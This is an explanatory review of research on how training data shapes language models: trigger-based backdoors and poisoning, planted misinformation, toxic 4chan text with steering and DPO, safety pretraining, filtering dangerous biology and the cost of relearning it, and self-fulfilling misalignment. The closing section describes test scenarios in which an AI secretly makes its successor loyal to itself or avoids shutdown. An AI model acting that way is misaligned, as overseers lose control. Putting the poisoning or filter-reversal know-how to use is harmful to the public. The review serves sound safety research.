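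A dataset might have 100 harmful examples that contain a trigger and another 100 that match an ordinary prompt. No clean example contains the trigger, but 900 match the ordinary prompt. A developer then collects ten times as much clean data.

| Context | Harmful examples | Clean examples | Harmful share | Clean examples after the increase | Harmful share after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
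| Trigger | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Ordinary prompt | 100 | 900 | 10% | 9,000 | 1.1% |

The extra data dilutes the harmful examples for the ordinary prompt and leaves the trigger alone. The gradient for a single token shows what this does to training. Let s be the harmful share within a context, and P the probability that the model gives to the harmful continuation there. Harmful examples contribute P − 1 and clean ones P, so the average gradient on that continuation's logit is

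s(P − 1) + (1 − s)P = P − s,

which is zero when P equals s. For the ordinary prompt, the model settles at a probability of 10%, and more training on the same mixture will not move it. That would explain why doubling the exposure changed so little in the image experiment. After the trigger, s is 1, so every poisoned example pushes P further up and no clean example pushes it down. How far P has risen by the end of training then depends on how many poisoned examples the model has trained on.

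Real networks are more complicated, because a training step on one context also changes predictions in others. Image generators use a different loss, but it also trains them to match the mixture of images that goes with similar captions.

The same reasoning offers an explanation for why 1.2% unsafe training images led to 20.6% unsafe output. Captions that resemble an adversarial prompt are probably much more common among unsafe images than among safe ones. If they are k times as common, the unsafe share among the matching images is

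s = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

with p written as a fraction. For k = 82, this comes to 50% when p is 1.2%, 81% at 5% and 90% at 9.6%, which levels off much as the measured rates did. The value of 82 was chosen to put the halfway point at 1.2%, so the match shows only that the idea is plausible.

The results of Pallakonda and colleagues also fit, because clean examples curbed the behaviour only on prompts without the trigger, where those examples compete. A context can also be narrow even when no attacker has made it so. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) looks for an "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images from which a generator can copy a named person or art style. The number of images is a natural measure there, because few images of anything else have that person's name in the caption.

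### Harm without a trigger

If competition with clean data determines the effect, the share of harmful data should predict behaviour where clean data covers similar inputs, and the count should predict it elsewhere, with or without a trigger. Evidence from language models mostly fits this, although few experiments separate share from count cleanly. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) does so for a hidden preference trained into a model without a trigger, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

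In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) put true and false statements in direct competition. They continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on true and false statements about the same facts, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer for 5–9% of the questions. This rose to 27–33% with 50% false statements, and to above 55% with 90% or more. The percentage of false answers probably stayed below the percentage of false statements because the models had learned the true answers in their original pretraining. Raising the share of false statements also raised their number, so the experiment supports the role of competition but does not rule out an effect of the number itself.

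Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and used no trigger. Their results suggest that the number of planted tokens can matter even without a trigger, which does not fit a simple rule that count matters with a trigger and share matters without one. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a model with 65 million parameters and 0.1% planted text trained on about 2.6 million planted tokens, and one with 709 million parameters and 0.01% trained on about 2.8 million. Preference for the favoured brand rose by nearly the same amount in both, 18.6 and 17.6 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. At a constant share of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which had trained on 20 times as many planted tokens.

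The number of planted examples seems to predict this effect better than their share of the data, although larger models may also learn more from each example. Competition between clean and planted text could still explain the result, because ordinary web text rarely compares Citroën with Renault and so may do little to contradict the planted claims. But this explanation is a bit too convenient unless someone measures how much competing text there is.

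A small share of the whole dataset can also be a large share of what a model learns about one subject. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training a model on text that included 100 passages from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and only 24 had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Afterwards, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

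The wording of the posts mattered as well as their number. When Tian and Rizoiu corrected the figure to 24 but kept the misleading language about arrests, the model still generated the claim that arsonists had been arrested. A filter that checked only the figure would have let those posts through.

In the best-known case of harm from a tiny share of false text, Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) planted medical misinformation in a language model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false text made up 0.001% of the data, yet harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%. The review gives no baseline, so the absolute size of the increase is unclear. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so routine testing would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues countered this by checking the model's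 answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with the false claims. If true text about the same claims made up another 0.009%, to take an illustrative figure, one in ten of the relevant passages would be false. This could explain the apparent conflict with the image experiment, where much larger proportions had modest effects. But testing a single dose can't show whether the effect came from the number of false passages or from their share of the text about those claims.

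Evidence from ordinary training data gives some support to the idea that the local share matters. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined how often documents in real training corpora supported disputed medical claims, such as the claim that chelation therapy treats cancer. Among three models with open training data, those trained on a higher percentage of supporting documents seemed more likely to repeat such claims. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, which also differ in other ways. A better test would keep the model and the false documents fixed and vary only the number of true documents about the same claim.

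## Toxic forum posts in pretraining

More harmful data in pretraining does not always make the finished model more harmful, because developers post-train a base model before releasing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and obscenity, to the pretraining data of a small language model. The base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. But after the team applied methods for suppressing toxicity, the models trained on 4chan posts were less toxic than the one trained without them.

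### The side effects of toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Their toxicity filters used Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be insulting, threatening or profane. The strictest filter removed every document with a score above 0.3, which was 39% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. The model trained on the remaining text produced 52% less toxic output than one trained on unfiltered data, but it was about 5% worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

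Most of the loss in recognition came from two test sets designed to fool classifiers, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two fell by less than two points. Having 39% less text to learn from could explain some of the loss. But when Longpre and colleagues removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, recognition improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%. Toxic text therefore seems to teach a model both to produce toxicity and to recognise it. Li and colleagues suspected that a model with a better grasp of toxicity would be easier to steer away from it.

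### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept this clean text constant and added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, with two training runs at each level. Because the team only added posts, the experiment can't separate the effects of the number of posts, their share of the data and the model's exposure to them. The models' general knowledge barely changed, with scores between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

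The main method for suppressing toxicity was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, without retraining it. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and each outputs a list of numbers. The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to distinguish toxic text from harmless text. They then shifted the outputs of the top 30 heads away from toxicity, at three strengths.

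The steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 10%, then more toxic at higher shares, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

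| Steering | 4chan share | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

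With weak steering, the 10% model was less than half as toxic as the clean one on ToxiGen, with almost the same loss. A written instruction to be respectful also worked better on the 10% model, lowering its toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 24.8, while the clean model stayed at 31.0.

The lowest figures in the table overstate the benefit. Strong steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 2.6 but raised its perplexity from about 14 to about 25. A fairer comparison uses models with similar losses, such as the 10% model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 10% model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Real Toxicity Prompts is probably the more independent test, because the team trained its probes on ToxiGen. The case for adding 4chan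 text is therefore stronger for light steering than for heavy steering.

### How rare concepts come to share a direction

Neural networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in a space with many dimensions. A layer's activity is a point in that space, and the further the point lies in the direction for toxicity, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

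Li and colleagues propose that how much a concept's direction overlaps with those of other concepts depends on how common the concept is in the training data. If toxic text is rare, confusing toxicity with something else adds little to the total loss, so training does little to separate them. The direction for toxicity then lies close to those of unrelated but more common concepts, and steering away from toxicity disturbs them as well. With more toxic text, training separates toxicity from other concepts, so steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

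The team measures the overlap by a quantity named entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, written as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions lie on the same line, so a change along one is also a change along the other.

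For example, if three concepts lie in a plane with their lines evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 10 degrees apart, those two concepts have an entanglement of 0.98, while the third can be nearly perpendicular to both, with an entanglement of 0.09. Pushing the model's activity 10 units along one direction moves it 10 × (v_i · v_j) units along another. Steering one of the two close concepts by 10 units therefore shifts the other by 9.8 units, whereas steering the third by 10 shifts each of the others by only 0.9.

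Li and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only four dimensions. The training data came from three sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols by its own rules. The network therefore had 12 patterns to represent in four dimensions, so at least one pair must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The team made one source rarer than the others, varied how rare it was, and ran the training ten times on each dataset. As the rare source supplied more data, the entanglement of its patterns dropped sharply towards the average for the other patterns.

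The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct because the team did not measure entanglement there. It compared probes in the clean model with probes in the model trained on 25% 4chan text. Probes in the 25% model were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more heads had very accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. These results show that toxicity became easier to detect, which fits the explanation, but they do not show that its direction overlapped less with others.

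The explanation also doesn't account for toxicity rising again above 10%. Perhaps the benefit of a cleaner direction levels off while the base model keeps getting more toxic.

### Limits of the 4chan result

Developers don't usually use steering to make a model safe, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the result held for two standard methods: fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one a judge preferred.

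| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The same U-shape appears with DPO and fine-tuning, so the effect isn't limited to steering. The low point is at 10% to 15%. The U-shape is pronounced for DPO but small for fine-tuning, where the best model beat the clean one by only about two points. Neither method improved the clean model much from its scores of 41.4 and 31.2 before post-training. However, the preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection that does not target toxicity. Post-training designed to reduce toxicity might also work well on the clean model, which would leave less room for the 4chan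 text to help.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The researchers optimised prompts to make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model. With only 200 requests, this gap could be due to chance.

The toxic text also came from only one forum, 4chan, which is extreme. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the benefit could come from informal conversation in general. However, experiments with text about misbehaving AI have found a similar reversal after post-training, so the evidence that harmful text can help is not limited to 4chan.

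The biggest uncertainty is whether the result holds at larger scale. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model, and the outcome could depend on whether a clean toxicity direction requires a certain amount of toxic data or a certain share. The 10% model trained on about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens that is 0.1% toxic would contain 10 billion toxic tokens, five times as many. If the amount matters, ordinary web text already contains enough toxicity for a large model, but if the share matters, a developer would have to include a trillion toxic tokens to reach 10%. Larger models also have more dimensions, so there should be less overlap between features to remove.

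Toxic text can still do harm in a model that gets no further treatment. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which used small models and little data, removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced social bias. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did not have the same effect.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer may be able to teach a model about harmful material without training it on the original text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant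 refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned such dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

Every model then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples, and almost never complied with harmful requests afterwards. Differences appeared after the team fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems, which weakened their refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this fine-tuning.

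| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The rest of the table shows that the type of text matters a great deal, because material derived from harmful pages lowered compliance well below the level for the original pages. The table doesn't show which type works best, because each row adds text to the row before, so quantity and type change together, and because the refusals closely resemble the behaviour in the test.

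The team also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm. Compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the tags only in post-training. SafeBeam, a decoding method that uses the tags, compares several possible continuations as the model writes and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

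Rewriting can make even 4chan posts less toxic. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the collection that Li and colleagues used. The rewritten posts scored lower for toxicity than conversations the same model generated from scratch. But less toxic training data does not guarantee a better-behaved model. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

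The weak results for filtering toxic text may not apply to filtering dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data because the words are unfamiliar, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in harmful ways.

### When to introduce safety text

The effect of safety text also depends on when the model trains on it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) follows up on the work of Maini and colleagues. The team started with safe text only and added the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when the team added this text at 20% or 60%, and least safe when they never added it. After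 fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best.

With SafeBeam, training with tags from the start worked best. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models trained this way. This fits the idea that a clear internal representation of harm helps methods that use it, such as steering. But these models were not the safest under ordinary decoding, so a clear representation does not by itself make a model behave well.

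A later start also meant less safety text overall. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. In all their runs, the safety text continued to the end of pretraining once it had begun, so they could not tell whether early safety text has a lasting effect.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained model with about a billion parameters and trained copies of it on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy trained on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them, and another trained on ordinary web text. After identical fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO for general helpfulness then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in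 the web copy but only 24.0 in the safety copy.

Two more copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first, apparently because the later web text had erased the safety text's benefit.

The protection also depended on how much other text the model had already seen. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but only about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Their share of the training history fell from 1% to about 0.01%. Using only 5 million tokens of safety text after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, also a share of about 0.01%, left almost no protection. For this kind of text, share seems to predict the effect better than absolute amount.

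However, the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety text had preserved a general tendency to refuse more than it had preserved the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

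## Removing dangerous biology from pretraining

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of several language models. The models ended up with much less of the targeted knowledge and about the same general ability. The team was mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can monitor a model on its own servers, but a downloaded model has only the protection built into its weights. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added in post-training.

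### What the filter removed

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and question-and-answer material. They tested dangerous knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not hazardous in itself.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version removed every document with two or more of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the second stage, and removed only 4.96% of documents in that stage. The word list was deliberately broad. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were off target. The filtered models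 trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

A model that knows little biology can still score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Chance is 25% on both versions. The last column averages four standard tests of general ability.

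| Filter in first stage | Filter in second stage | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

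The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version but well above chance on multiple choice. Some of that higher multiple-choice score may come from guesswork that the team failed to screen out. The small gains in general ability come almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

The filter lowered the number and the share of target documents together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also provides little evidence about smaller doses. The team released a model trained with a much lighter filter, which removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents, but left it out of these comparisons.

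AI companies have filtered similar material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. This cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% without harming useful ones. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the data for an open-weight model. But companies reveal little about their pretraining, so outsiders can't tell how much they remove. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, complained about this secrecy in Fortune (2025).

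### Relearning the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the subject, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected only by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

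In absolute terms, the protection is modest. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of what the models had trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. That assumes someone already has the right text, which may be harder to get than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

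The team also tried adding false biology to the second stage of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect a model better than ignorance. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores. The team suspects the false documents still taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which made answers easier to guess.

### Missing facts and missing reluctance

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the input. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested models with and without the abstract in the input. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts, but not the models' ability to understand text on the subject or their tendency to answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, though no combination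 of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together.

This may explain why filtering durably removes biological knowledge, while filtering toxic text can leave a model easier to misuse. Earlier researchers had proposed that a model must understand harmful material to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, which require no precise information. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so a model trained without that part has nowhere to learn them.

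This is plausible given how gradient descent works. A model is unlikely to assign a high probability to the right name or number in an obscure fact unless it has trained on text that states or implies the fact. But a compliant answer to a harmful request starts much like any other helpful answer, and the remaining data contains many helpful answers.

The team tested the idea on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison with the biology models is confounded because those models were four times larger, had no post-training as assistants,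 and had trained on different text. A better experiment would filter both kinds of material from one corpus and measure both outcomes in the same model.

Harmless fine-tuning provides some further support. It restored none of the missing biology, but it made both the language models of Maini and colleagues and the filtered image generator of Friedrich and colleagues less safe. A little harmless training is apparently enough to bring out a general readiness to comply, but Wikipedia articles on other subjects can't supply missing facts about viruses.

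Rathi and Radford show that a developer can remove a subject from a model's training data and still train the model to refuse questions about it. They filtered out medicine, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. A model whose training data had medical words removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Removing whole documents worked much worse, producing a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. However, the models trained with medical words removed struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse the whole missing subject, but probably not to refuse one part of it and discuss another.

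The division between facts and propensities is not strict, however. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text and removed viral proteins from the training data. The largest filtered model was worse than the unfiltered model at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of other proteins closed 63% of the original gap, although the new data contained nothing about viruses. Some of what looks like specialist knowledge is a general skill that a model can acquire from related material. The success of filtering probably depends on whether the remaining data contains enough to rebuild the behaviour, and for most propensities it does.

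### How complete the removal has to be

If 1% of the 410 million web documents in *Deep Ignorance* contained dangerous biology and the filter caught 98% of those, about 80,000 would remain. That is more than 300 times the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, yet the filtered models scored near chance on the harder test. A likely reason is that all 250 documents trained the same behaviour, while the missed documents would cover thousands of separate facts, most of them too rare to learn.

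Small leaks matter more when all the missed text teaches the same thing. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by filtering the Spanish stories out of a collection of English and Spanish children's stories. The model's grasp of Spanish improved quickly once even a small percentage of the Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford similarly found that the first few errors did the most damage when they deliberately mislabelled some of the medical text. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove far more text, but the model also loses some harmless knowledge.

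#### Filtering single tokens

Document filters miss some material that appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A document filter can remove such a phrase only by discarding the whole page.

They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, and tried two ways of using the labels. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no gradient from predicting them. In the other, they also replace each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original token. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

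They measured the effect as a slowdown, which is the compute spent on the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token filtering with placeholders. The larger figure extrapolates a trend below the smallest model they trained, so its exact size is unreliable. But the token-filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, which supports the conclusion that models learn a good deal from fragments in otherwise harmless documents.

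#### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues tried to make missed text less harmful instead of finding more of it. Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as that subject changes only the reserved part. The method switches off the reserved part for some of the other text, so that the model learns to do without it. After training, the developers delete the reserved part.

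The advantage is that unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change the reserved part, because knowledge of the subject is already there. In the Spanish experiment, the team left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

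A more realistic test used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It removed more biology than a filter that also cut medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps with either the method or the broad filter, 325 with a filter that removed only biology articles, and 50 with RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training.

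*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each subject has its own removable module, so a developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering when the labels were accurate, and much better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

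Shilov and colleagues worried that larger models would need more accurate filters because they can learn from fewer examples. So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models still have more knowledge of the removed subject than smaller filtered ones. If the danger begins at a fixed level of knowledge, larger models may still need stricter filters.

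#### Broader removal and active suppression

Removing a wider category of data brings diminishing returns. Maiwald and colleagues compared two filters in a protein model with 650 million parameters. One removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data), and the other removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The second filter removed 42 times as much data, but the resulting increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. Narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed and left performance on other families intact. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance for under $80.

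A developer can also train the model to be worse at predicting the removed text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens in their data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The first two columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers the model had to train on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

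| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Relearning was about 20 times as slow with suppression as with filtering alone. RMU reduced medical knowledge the most at first, but this was nearly as easy to reverse as plain filtering, so a low score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how long the protection will last. Suppression's advantage over token filtering was less durable on medical exams, where the two methods were level after longer fine-tuning.

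These relearning figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering questions about specific facts. Every method in the table also damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or removable modules to separate the two.

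## Articles and stories about misbehaving AI in pretraining

Text about AI could affect a model differently from text about biology, because it describes how systems like the model behave. Many AIs in science fiction, news stories and safety research lie, scheme or turn on their makers. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what different kinds of characters will do. When a developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant, it may predict, and so produce, the behaviour that its training text attributes to AIs.

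Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) and urged AI companies to act quickly if tests confirmed it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis directly by pretraining several models that differed only in their training data about AI.

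### Four models and two sets of questions

The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a late phase of pretraining called midtraining. One model trained on this text unfiltered. For another, the team removed most text about AI. The other two trained on the unfiltered text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

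To compare the models, the team wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the new system the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The team recorded how often each model picked it, averaged over eight versions of every question. Each option came first in half of the versions, so a model that guessed would score 50%.

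Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 generated 2,671 of the questions from essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety. For each of these, the team produced an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose badly, and about as many in which it chose well. The documents imitated forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads to new situations.

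The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of added documents were the same size and covered the same situations, but the aligned ones had a much larger effect. They lowered the rate by 36 points on questions with matching documents and by 34 points on the other questions. The misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points on questions with matching documents and made no difference on the others. Even the 51% is weak evidence of harm, because guessing would produce almost the same score.

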